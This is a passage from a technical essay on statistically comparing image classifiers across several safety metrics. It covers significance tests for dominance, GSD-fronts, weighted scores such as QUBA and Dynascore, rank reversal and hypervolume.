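Most tables compare every method with the same baseline run. The recursion for the size of the Pareto front then gives a chance of about 0.30 that at least one of the 20 methods dominates the baseline. The expected number of false winners is still 20/32, or about 0.6, so when there are any, there are about two on average. They tend to occur together because an unlucky baseline run makes many methods look good at once. Giving the baseline more seeds than any single method is therefore worthwhile, since its noise affects every comparison.

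Correlation between the metrics raises each method's chance of winning on all of them by luck. If all five rose and fell together, a method identical to the one it was compared with would win on every metric half the time.

### Better on all, better on some, no worse

In this invented example, the experimenter trains the baseline and a new method with many seeds and measures all five metrics on every network. Positive gains are improvements. The $p$-value is the chance of a gain at least this large if the method had no effect on that measure. The lower limit is the gain minus 1.645 standard errors, which is the bottom of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

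| Measure | Average gain | Standard error | $p$-value | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | 3.0 | 0.8 | under 0.001 | 1.68 |
| Prediction consistency | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.106 | −0.16 |
| Calibration | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.85 |
| Anomaly detection | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.773 | −0.96 |

The claim that the method is better on every measure requires each of the five tests to pass at the usual 5% level. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it needs no correction for the number of tests. If the claim is false, there is at least one measure on which the method isn't better, and the test for that measure has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that all five pass is therefore also at most 5%, however the metrics are correlated. Here the claim fails on adversarial robustness and anomaly detection.

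Requiring all five tests to pass is strict. Suppose a method really is better on all five measures, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so the method would fail about two times out of three. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 96% power in each test, which takes roughly 80% more seeds. A failure is therefore weak evidence against a method, especially with few seeds.

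The experimenter does need a correction to claim that the method is better on at least some measures. With five independent tests at the 5% level, a method that improves nothing has a 23% chance of passing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each test has to pass at 1%, and the chance of any false pass falls to at most 5%. In the example, corruption robustness and calibration pass, but prediction consistency doesn't.

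A claim that the method is no worse needs a margin, because no experiment can show that a loss is exactly zero. In anomaly detection, the measured loss of 0.3 points isn't significant, but that isn't enough to support the claim, because the true loss could well be 0.9. If the experimenter said beforehand that a loss of up to 1 point is acceptable, the method passes on all five measures, since every lower limit is above −1. With a margin of half a point, the method fails. The margin plays the same role as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in dominance.

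Combining the last two claims gives a practical test for a Pareto improvement. The method must be worse by no more than the margin on every measure and, after correction, better on at least one. Both parts must pass at the 5% level, and combining them requires no further correction.

Jansen and colleagues describe a "one-test", which accepts a method that is significantly better on at least one metric and not significantly worse on any other. This treats a failure to detect a loss as evidence that there is none, and it doesn't correct for the number of metrics. With five independent metrics, a method identical to the one it is compared with would pass with probability $0.95^5 - 0.90^5$, about 18%. Jansen and colleagues found in simulations that the one-test produces too many false claims, and left it out of their comparison on real data.

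### Dominance across data sets

Training with more seeds shows whether a result would hold after retraining, but not whether it would hold on other data sets. Jansen and colleagues address the second question with generalised stochastic dominance (GSD), their ordering based on every utility function that fits the metrics.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, give an example with accuracy and training time on four data sets. Here are two of its classifiers, renamed A and B:

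| Classifier | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| B | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

B wins on the first two data sets and A on the last two, so neither dominates on all four. But if we ignore which data set each result came from, B has the same results as A, except for a 0.99 where A has 0.96. So anyone who prefers higher accuracy and shorter training gets more value from B on average, however they weigh the two.

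This argument assumes that an accuracy of 0.91 is equally good on every data set. Jansen and colleagues require scores to be comparable across data sets and leave differences in difficulty to future work. The assumption is questionable for image classifiers, because a corruption error of 30% would be excellent on CIFAR-100 but poor on CIFAR-10.

GSD can also use the size of the differences between classifiers. For example, a lead of 5 points in accuracy and 3 in AUROC must count for at least as much as a lead of 2 points in accuracy and 1 in AUROC.

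Infinitely many utility functions meet these conditions, so Jansen and colleagues look for the one that is least favourable to A:

$$\min_u\ \frac{1}{s}\sum_{D}\big[u(\phi(A,D)) - u(\phi(B,D))\big]$$

Here $\phi(A,D)$ is the list of A's scores on data set $D$, $s$ is the number of data sets, and $u$ turns a list of scores into a value between 0 and 1. The conditions on $u$ are all linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the minimum. If the minimum is at least zero, A dominates B on these data sets.

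To test whether this could be luck, Jansen and colleagues pool the score lists of both classifiers, split them at random into two equal groups, and recompute the minimum, repeating this many times. The result is significant at the 5% level if the real minimum is higher than 95% of the reshuffled ones. A significant result is evidence that the two classifiers differ in A's favour, but it doesn't strictly prove that A dominates B. They explain that a test of that exact claim would be difficult to construct.

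### What the tests could and couldn't order

Jansen and colleagues used GSD to compare eight classifiers on 16 small two-class data sets, using accuracy, the area under the ROC curve and the Brier score. The classifiers were decision trees, combinations of trees, and linear models rather than neural networks. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, dominated all the others on these data sets. Random forests and boosted stumps (a simpler kind of boosting) came next, and neither dominated the other under any setting.

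The statistical tests confirmed less of this order. In the basic version, only one pair of classifiers differed significantly, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. A second version requires every real difference to have a value of at least 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This barely changes the ordering but lets the test distinguish weak dominance from strong. Jansen and colleagues report that in this version all seven other classifiers beat the single decision tree, and gradient boosting beat everything except random forests and the plain linear model.

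That list seems longer than a strict correction for multiple comparisons would allow. Eight classifiers form 56 ordered pairs, so under Bonferroni a result has to beat more than 99.9% of the reshuffles. By the published percentages, only four results do, and they are the wins of gradient boosting, boosted stumps, random forests and the plain linear model over the single tree.

Unequal tuning may also have affected the ranking. Jansen and colleagues tuned the penalty in three of the linear models on held-out data, but gave gradient boosting fixed settings. They suggest this is one reason gradient boosting failed to beat the plain linear model, and say tuning would probably improve all the results.

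The later paper introduces the GSD-front, the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates under GSD. The GSD-front always lies within the Pareto front, because a classifier that beats another on every data set also ranks higher under every utility function. To show that a new classifier is on the GSD-front, the test must reject the hypothesis that a competitor dominates it, for every competitor. This is again an intersection-union test, so each comparison can use the full 5% level. A variant with a corrected level finds the largest group of competitors for which the claim holds.

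Jansen and colleagues applied this to seven classifiers on 80 data sets, with accuracy, training time and prediction time as the metrics. All seven were on the Pareto front, but only three were on the GSD-front of the sample: random forests, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They then tested whether any competitor dominates a support vector machine. The corrected tests ruled this out for four competitors, but not for the decision tree or logistic regression. The result for the four would hold even if 7 of the 80 data sets were unrepresentative in the worst possible way.

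A second experiment compared a recently proposed classifier with five established ones on 62 data sets, using accuracy and two measures of robustness to noise. None of the five tests rejected its null hypothesis, so the new classifier could be on the front or dominated by any of the others.

These methods need many data sets, but comparisons of image classifiers on safety measures often use three. With three data sets, there are only 20 ways to divide the six pooled score lists into two groups of three. Even a perfect result therefore can't have a $p$-value below 1 in 20, and it would not remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are also far from a random sample of image collections.

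Jansen and colleagues say that the same approach can compare anything measured on several metrics over a random selection of instances. Random seeds would fit this description. With ten seeds per method on one data set, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 results into two groups of ten, which is enough for a test. Each result would also come from a single network, and there would be no need to compare scores between data sets. However, the conclusion would apply only to retraining on that data set.

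## Combining several measures into one score

Even if repeated training removed all doubt about the measurements, EDSR and PixMix could both remain on the ImageNet front. The choice between them would then depend on how much anomaly detection a user would give up for steadier predictions, and more data wouldn't settle that. Any rule that combines several metrics into one number, even a plain average, involves a value judgement of this kind.

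The weights in a combined score are easiest to defend when they reflect how much harm each kind of error does in a particular use. Suppose a system processes 1,000 foggy pictures and 100 foreign objects a day, and that mislabelling a foggy picture does 1 unit of harm while missing a foreign object does 20. Method A mislabels 40% of the foggy pictures and misses 30% of the foreign objects, while method B mislabels 45% and misses 20%. If the methods are otherwise equal, A's errors do 400 + 600 = 1,000 units of harm a day and B's do 450 + 400 = 850, so B is the better choice. With only 10 foreign objects a day, the totals would be 460 for A and 490 for B, and A would be the better choice.

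Jansen and colleagues accept a combined score in cases like this, because the problem itself determines how to combine the measures. People who publish general comparisons don't know how much each kind of failure matters to their readers, so they have to get their weights some other way.

### Methods that no weighted mean puts first

Here are three invented methods, scored from 0 to 1 on two metrics:

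| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Mean, equal weights | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

All three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on metric 1 and $1-w$ on metric 2, their weighted means are

$$A: 0.2 + 0.7w, \qquad B: 0.5, \qquad C: 0.9 - 0.7w$$

B beats A only if $w$ is below 3/7 (43%), and beats C only if $w$ is above 4/7 (57%). No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never comes first. On a plot, B lies below the straight line between A and C, and a weighted mean never ranks such a point first.

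If we rank the methods by their worst metric instead, B wins easily. This rule suits a system that fails as soon as any one property fails. But it ignores everything except the lowest score, so B's score would stay the same if its second metric rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The ranking also depends on how the metrics are scaled. Most ordinary ImageNet networks keep less than a tenth of their accuracy under AutoAttack. If that share were one of the metrics, it would usually be the lowest, and the rule would mostly rank methods by adversarial robustness.

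Preferring A and C to B is sometimes justified. If the metrics are accuracies on two kinds of pictures, choosing between A and C by coin toss for each picture gives an expected accuracy of 0.55 on both kinds, which is better than B. This argument doesn't apply to AUROC or calibration error, which don't average in this way.

### The holistic reliability score

Corso and colleagues use a weighted mean of their five properties, which they call the holistic reliability score:

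$$s_{\mathrm{HR}} = w_{\mathrm{ID}}s_{\mathrm{ID}} + w_{\mathrm{DS}}s_{\mathrm{DS}} + w_{\mathrm{ADV}}s_{\mathrm{ADV}} + w_{\mathrm{CAL}}s_{\mathrm{CAL}} + w_{\mathrm{OOD}}s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$$

Let $p$ be accuracy on ordinary pictures, $p_i$ accuracy on the $i$-th of $N$ changed test sets, and $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ accuracy under attack. The first three scores are

$$s_{\mathrm{ID}} = p, \qquad s_{\mathrm{DS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{p}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{ADV}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{adv}}}{p}$$

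The other two are

$$s_{\mathrm{CAL}} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{ECE}}}{0.5}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\mathrm{AUROC}_j$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{ECE}}$ is the average expected calibration error over the ordinary and changed test sets, and $j$ runs over the four detectors. Corso and colleagues say that the application should determine the weights, but they use 1/5 for each property in all their analyses.

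For example, suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.80 and keeps 75% of it on changed pictures and 10% under attack. Its average ECE is 0.08, which gives a calibration score of 0.84, and its average AUROC is 0.80. The combined score is

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.75 + 0.10 + 0.84 + 0.80}{5} \approx 0.66$$

A network with 0.66 on every property would have the same score, although it would be far harder to attack.

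Even with equal weights, the properties count unequally because their scales differ. The divisor of 0.5 is the ECE of a two-class network that is always certain and right half the time. Dividing by 0.5 makes one point of calibration error count as much as two points of accuracy. A network with many classes can have an ECE above 0.5, which makes its calibration score negative. On the other hand, a detector that guesses at random already has an AUROC of 0.5.

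Because of the ratios, an improvement can even lower the combined score. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.70 on ordinary pictures, 0.60 on changed ones and 0.50 under attack. Its first three scores add up to 0.70 + 0.86 + 0.71 = 2.27. If accuracy on ordinary pictures rises to 0.80 and nothing else changes, the three scores add up to 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.63 = 2.18. The improved network is at least as accurate on every test, but its combined score is about 0.02 lower.

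Corso and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses detail about a network, and they offer the score as one tool among others.

### QUBA and its exchange rates

Hesse and colleagues wanted to rank networks on nine dimensions with very different scales. Their score, QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), measures how many standard deviations a network is from the average network on each dimension, then takes a weighted mean:

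$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the network's result on dimension $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 326 networks, without the top and bottom 10%. Calibration error and number of parameters count negatively. The default weights are 1/3 for each kind of robustness and 1/2 each for object focus and shape bias, so that these related dimensions don't outweigh the others. The remaining four dimensions each have a weight of 1.

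The weights and standard deviations together fix how much of each dimension is worth one percentage point of accuracy. The last column of this table is calculated from the published, rounded values:

| Dimension | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight | Worth one point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1/3 | 0.23 |
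| Robustness to other domains | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Class balance | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1/2 | 0.013 |
| Shape bias | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Parameters (millions) | 55 | 43 | 1 | 14 |

The combined score treats one extra point of clean accuracy as worth the same as keeping another 23 points of it on corrupted pictures, and few users would agree with that. A point of corruption robustness counts for so little because the score divides by the standard deviation, which is large because networks differ widely on this measure. Part of that spread probably comes from the networks trained with the A1 recipe and its two shorter versions, which did surprisingly poorly on corrupted pictures. If an error in the evaluation caused those poor results, it would also have reduced the weight of corruption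 robustness in every other network's score.

### A high score with a poor metric

These are the five networks with the highest QUBA scores:

| Network | QUBA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.0039 | 0.83 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.0130 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.0023 | 0.81 |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0130 | 0.93 |
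| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.0048 | 0.82 |

Hiera-B-Plus ranks second even though its calibration error is about three standard deviations worse than average, because its class balance is roughly six or more standard deviations better than average. Its other eight dimensions, including calibration, add up to nearly zero when computed from the rounded values, so class balance accounts for nearly all of its lead over the average network. A user who needs trustworthy probabilities would do better with ConvNeXtV2-B, which ranks third, unless temperature scaling can correct Hiera-B-Plus's calibration.

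An extreme value on one measure can also greatly lower a network's combined score. The vision-language model CLIP-L/14 has 427 million parameters, almost nine standard deviations above the mean, and ranks 243rd with a score of −0.65. If a user with plenty of memory gave size no weight, CLIP-L/14 would score about 0.95, and the top network, EVA02-B/14, would rise from 1.08 to about 1.44.

A change of test can have a similar effect. When Hesse and colleagues measured adversarial robustness with AutoAttack, most networks scored close to zero and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This put adversarially trained networks more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of only 1/3, this added 1.1 to 1.3 to their total scores, and these networks took the top five places with accuracies of 0.73 to 0.77. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a different weight would fix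 this, but they also think it shows that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark. The standard deviation seems to be at least as much of a problem, because it is a poor measure of scale when most networks fail and a few succeed.

An advantage of QUBA is that its means and standard deviations are fixed, so adding a new network doesn't change the other networks' scores. The choice of reference networks also has little effect on the overall ranking. Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations five times from random samples of 100 networks, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.97. When they doubled the weight of one dimension or group at a time, the top five usually stayed much the same, except that doubling the weight of class balance brought in more of the Hiera family.

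### Prices taken from existing models

*Dynaboard* (2021), which describes a platform for evaluating language systems, introduced Dynascore to combine accuracy-like performance with properties such as memory use. The calculation first estimates how much of each metric model builders have given up, on average, for one more point of performance, a quantity economists call the marginal rate of substitution. Dividing each metric by its rate converts it into points of performance, and the score is a weighted average of the converted values.

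Suppose existing classifiers show that builders give up 2 points of AUROC for each point of accuracy. Ten points of AUROC are then worth 5 points of accuracy. Method X has an accuracy of 80 and an AUROC of 70, and method Y has 77 and 80. With equal weights,

$$X: \frac{80 + 70/2}{2} = 57.5, \qquad Y: \frac{77 + 80/2}{2} = 58.5$$

At a rate of 4, X would have 48.75 and Y 48.5, so the order would reverse.

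An explicit exchange rate between measures is easier to discuss than a standard deviation. *Dynaboard* also reports that averaging standardised scores gave less intuitive results. For example, the large language model T5 often ranked below a system that always gives the most common answer, because T5 used so much memory. CLIP-L/14 has the same problem under QUBA.

The estimated rate reflects the trade-offs builders have made, which may not match what users want. The estimate assumes that existing models are all equally useful overall, so that a gain in one metric exactly offsets a loss in another. If leaderboards have rewarded only accuracy, builders may have given up a lot of AUROC for each point of accuracy. The estimated rate of AUROC per point of accuracy is then high, so the new score also gives little weight to each point of AUROC.

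Choosing the rate still leaves the weights to be chosen. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) describes the suggested default, which gives half the weight to performance and divides the other half evenly among the remaining metrics, so adding a metric reduces the weight of every existing metric except performance.

### How much weight would reverse a ranking?

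Instead of defending one set of weights, an author can calculate where the winner changes. On CIFAR-100, the front contains only PixMix and Outlier Exposure. For each metric, let the worst of the eight methods score 0 and the best score 1:

| Measure | PixMix | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness (mCE) | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction consistency (mFR) | 1 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial robustness (PGD error) | 1 | 0.23 |
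| Calibration (RMS error) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 0.95 | 1 |

Let anomaly detection have a weight of $w$ and the other four measures share the rest equally. Outlier Exposure averages 0.259 on those four, so the two methods tie when

$$(1-w) + 0.946w = 0.259(1-w) + w$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.93$, so Outlier Exposure beats PixMix only if anomaly detection has more than 93% of the weight. The normalisation hardly changes this threshold, which is 90% with raw percentage points and 92% when the baseline is set to 0 and the best method to 1. In this comparison, PixMix is therefore the better choice for almost anyone who cares about all five measures.

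The choice between EDSR and PixMix on ImageNet is less stable. If we combine only prediction consistency and anomaly detection, in raw points, PixMix wins when anomaly detection has more than 32% of the weight. If we rescale each measure so that the baseline scores 0 and the best of the fourteen methods scores 1, that threshold falls to 9%. Leaving out the two adversarially trained networks, which few people would choose, raises it to 17%. Those networks have the most consistent predictions, so including them widens the consistency scale and shrinks EDSR's advantage on it.

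### Mean ranks and rank reversal

Ranking the methods on each metric and averaging each method's ranks avoids the problem of combining different units. Hesse and colleagues rejected this for QUBA because ranks ignore the size of differences and can change when someone adds a new model.

Two methods are enough to show the second problem. A is better than B on metric 1 and worse on metric 2, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. Now a third method, C, comes between them on metric 1 and below both on metric 2:

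| Method | Place on metric 1 | Place on metric 2 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Adding C breaks the tie in A's favor, although neither A nor B has changed. Nobody would choose C, because it is worse than A on both metrics. If C had instead ranked between A and B on metric 2 and below both on metric 1, B would have won.

The CIFAR-100 results contain a full reversal in rank order. These are the mean ranks on the five safety measures, first for the six methods other than AugMix and PixMix, and then for all eight. Tied methods each receive the average of the places they occupy.

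| Method | Mean rank among six | Mean rank among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| AutoAugment | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Baseline | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Adding the two newer methods moves Outlier Exposure from behind Mixup and AutoAugment to ahead of both. The newer methods beat Mixup and AutoAugment on anomaly detection but don't beat Outlier Exposure, so Outlier Exposure loses fewer places. The order of the older methods therefore depends on when someone compiles the table.

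### Metrics as voters

Rank reversal is an old problem in the theory of elections. Zhang and Hardt (*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, 2024) treat models as candidates and the tasks of a benchmark as voters. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (*Vote'n'Rank*, 2022) describe averaging as an unspoken utilitarian rule and propose ranking systems with methods from social choice theory instead.

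Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result in that theory, to ordinal benchmarks. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on their order on each task, regardless of which other models are present.
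- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Zhang and Hardt's example has nine tasks and ranks models by how often they beat the others. Four tasks give the order 1, 2, 3, three give 2, 3, 1, and two give 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons, and model 3 wins 7. The example then adds a fourth model, which is worse than model 2 on every task but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains six, so model 2 leads by 19 to 16. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but its rankings give 16.) As with mean ranks, the winner depends on whether the comparison includes a model that nobody should choose.

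The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because they use more than the order of the models, but averages have a related weakness. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% on a task with ten classes, and someone replaces half of the test labels with random ones. The expected scores fall to 45% and 40%. The order is the same, but the gap has halved, so the task has less influence on the average. The settings of a safety test can change its influence in the same way. If an attack reduces every network to zero accuracy, as PGD did on ImageNet, all the networks get the same score and the test has no effect on their order in the average.

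To study this in practice, Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree and how far the final ranking moves under changes that should be irrelevant. Their measure of disagreement, which they call diversity, is

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

for $n$ tasks and $m$ models. To get $\Sigma$, one adds up each model's ranks over all tasks and sums the squared deviations of these totals from their average. $W$ is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders are unrelated. The five safety measures and eight methods on CIFAR-100 give $\Sigma = 626$ and a diversity of about 0.40.

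Among seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None balanced diversity and stability better than an interpolation between a benchmark that repeats a single task and one with random rankings.

This trade-off is a problem for combined safety scores, since we measure five properties to capture differences that a single one would miss. But the trade-off has only been observed in existing benchmarks and doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. Zhang and Hardt also measure sensitivity by the largest change in ranking they can produce, so an ordinary addition to a table may change the ranking much less. A method that leads on nearly every metric, as PixMix does on CIFAR-100, is hard to displace under any reasonable rule.

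Real rankings may also have enough structure to avoid the impossibility result. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds that the rankings from a language benchmark are single-peaked. This means the models can be arranged in one line such that, for every task, the models on each side of the top-ranked one rank lower the further they are from it. Single-peaked rankings rule out cycles in majority comparisons, such as the one in Zhang and Hardt's example, where model 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Each comparison on safety metrics would need to be checked for this structure.

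### Hypervolume

Hypervolume scores a method by the region of results that it dominates, down to a chosen reference point. With two metrics, this region is a rectangle. For the three methods at the start, with the reference point at (0, 0), the areas are

$$A: 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18, \qquad B: 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25, \qquad C: 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

So B wins, because a product favours balanced results.

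Hypervolume is most useful for comparing sets of results. Suppose A, B and C are networks trained with three settings of one method. Their rectangles overlap, so we add up the combined area from left to right, counting overlaps once, and get $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. Every setting that offers a useful compromise adds to the method's score, and we don't have to choose one setting before comparing methods.

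Choosing the reference point is a value judgement, because it can change which method scores higher. Suppose one method has an accuracy of 0.58 on corrupted pictures and an AUROC of 0.82, and another has 0.66 and 0.71. Measured from (0, 0), the first method has the larger area, 0.476 against 0.469. Measured from (0.5, 0.5), the second has the larger area, 0.034 against 0.026. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, so the second reference point is at least as reasonable as the first. If the reference point is the baseline, any single method that does worse than the baseline on one metric gets an area of zero, so only Pareto improvements can score above zero.

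### Minimum standards or full compensation

A weighted mean allows full compensation, so a large enough gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another, up to the limits of the scales. This is reasonable if the harms add together, as in the example with foggy pictures and foreign objects, but a poor fit if one failure makes the system unusable. For example, a network that misses most foreign objects may be unacceptable in a medical scanner however steady its predictions are.

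The alternative is to set minimum standards and then rank the methods that meet them. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* lists two versions for search systems. One sets a maximum delay or cost and ranks by accuracy, and the other sets a minimum accuracy and ranks by delay or cost. Different limits can suit different users, such as those with a mobile phone and those with a data centre. If the minimum is 0.4 on both metrics, only B qualifies among the three invented methods.

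Setting minimum standards also takes judgement. Corso and colleagues chose not to set any because acceptable levels depend so much on the application. Aviation can require a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour, while medicine accepts much higher rates when the alternative is also risky.

A strict limit can also separate methods that barely differ. With a minimum AUROC of 80, a method at 79.9 fails and one at 80.1 passes, although the difference may be noise. A method whose true average is exactly 80 will fail about half the time. Requiring the lower confidence limit to be above 80 makes lucky passes less likely, but it also rejects more methods that are good enough. Improvement above the minimum doesn't count unless the later ranking includes that metric.

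The best approach for most deployments seems to be setting minimum standards for failures that good results elsewhere can't offset, and combining the other measures into a weighted score. A general benchmark has less reason to set minimum standards, because a level that is right for a wildlife camera could be far too low for a vehicle.

### Publishing the profile with the weights

Publishing every metric alongside the score takes little effort and lets readers combine them by their own rule. Readers also need the weights, the normalisation constants and the direction of each metric, since "equal weights" alone could describe any of the scales above. It is also useful to report the range of weights over which a method wins. "PixMix wins unless anomaly detection has more than 93% of the weight" is more informative than two scores, and it helps readers who disagree with the author's weights.

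The objection to a profile of nine numbers is that busy readers will form a vague overall impression from it, which implicitly weights the measures in a way nobody can check. With a combined score, the weights are explicit and everyone gets the same answer. That is a good reason to publish a score alongside the profile, with weights fixed before the results are known. If the author picks the weights afterwards, they can make either A or C win in the three-method example.

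Hesse and colleagues publish all nine values for each of their 326 networks, along with the means and standard deviations. Readers can use these to see that Hiera-B-Plus ranks second because of its class balance, or to recalculate the score of CLIP-L/14 without its size.
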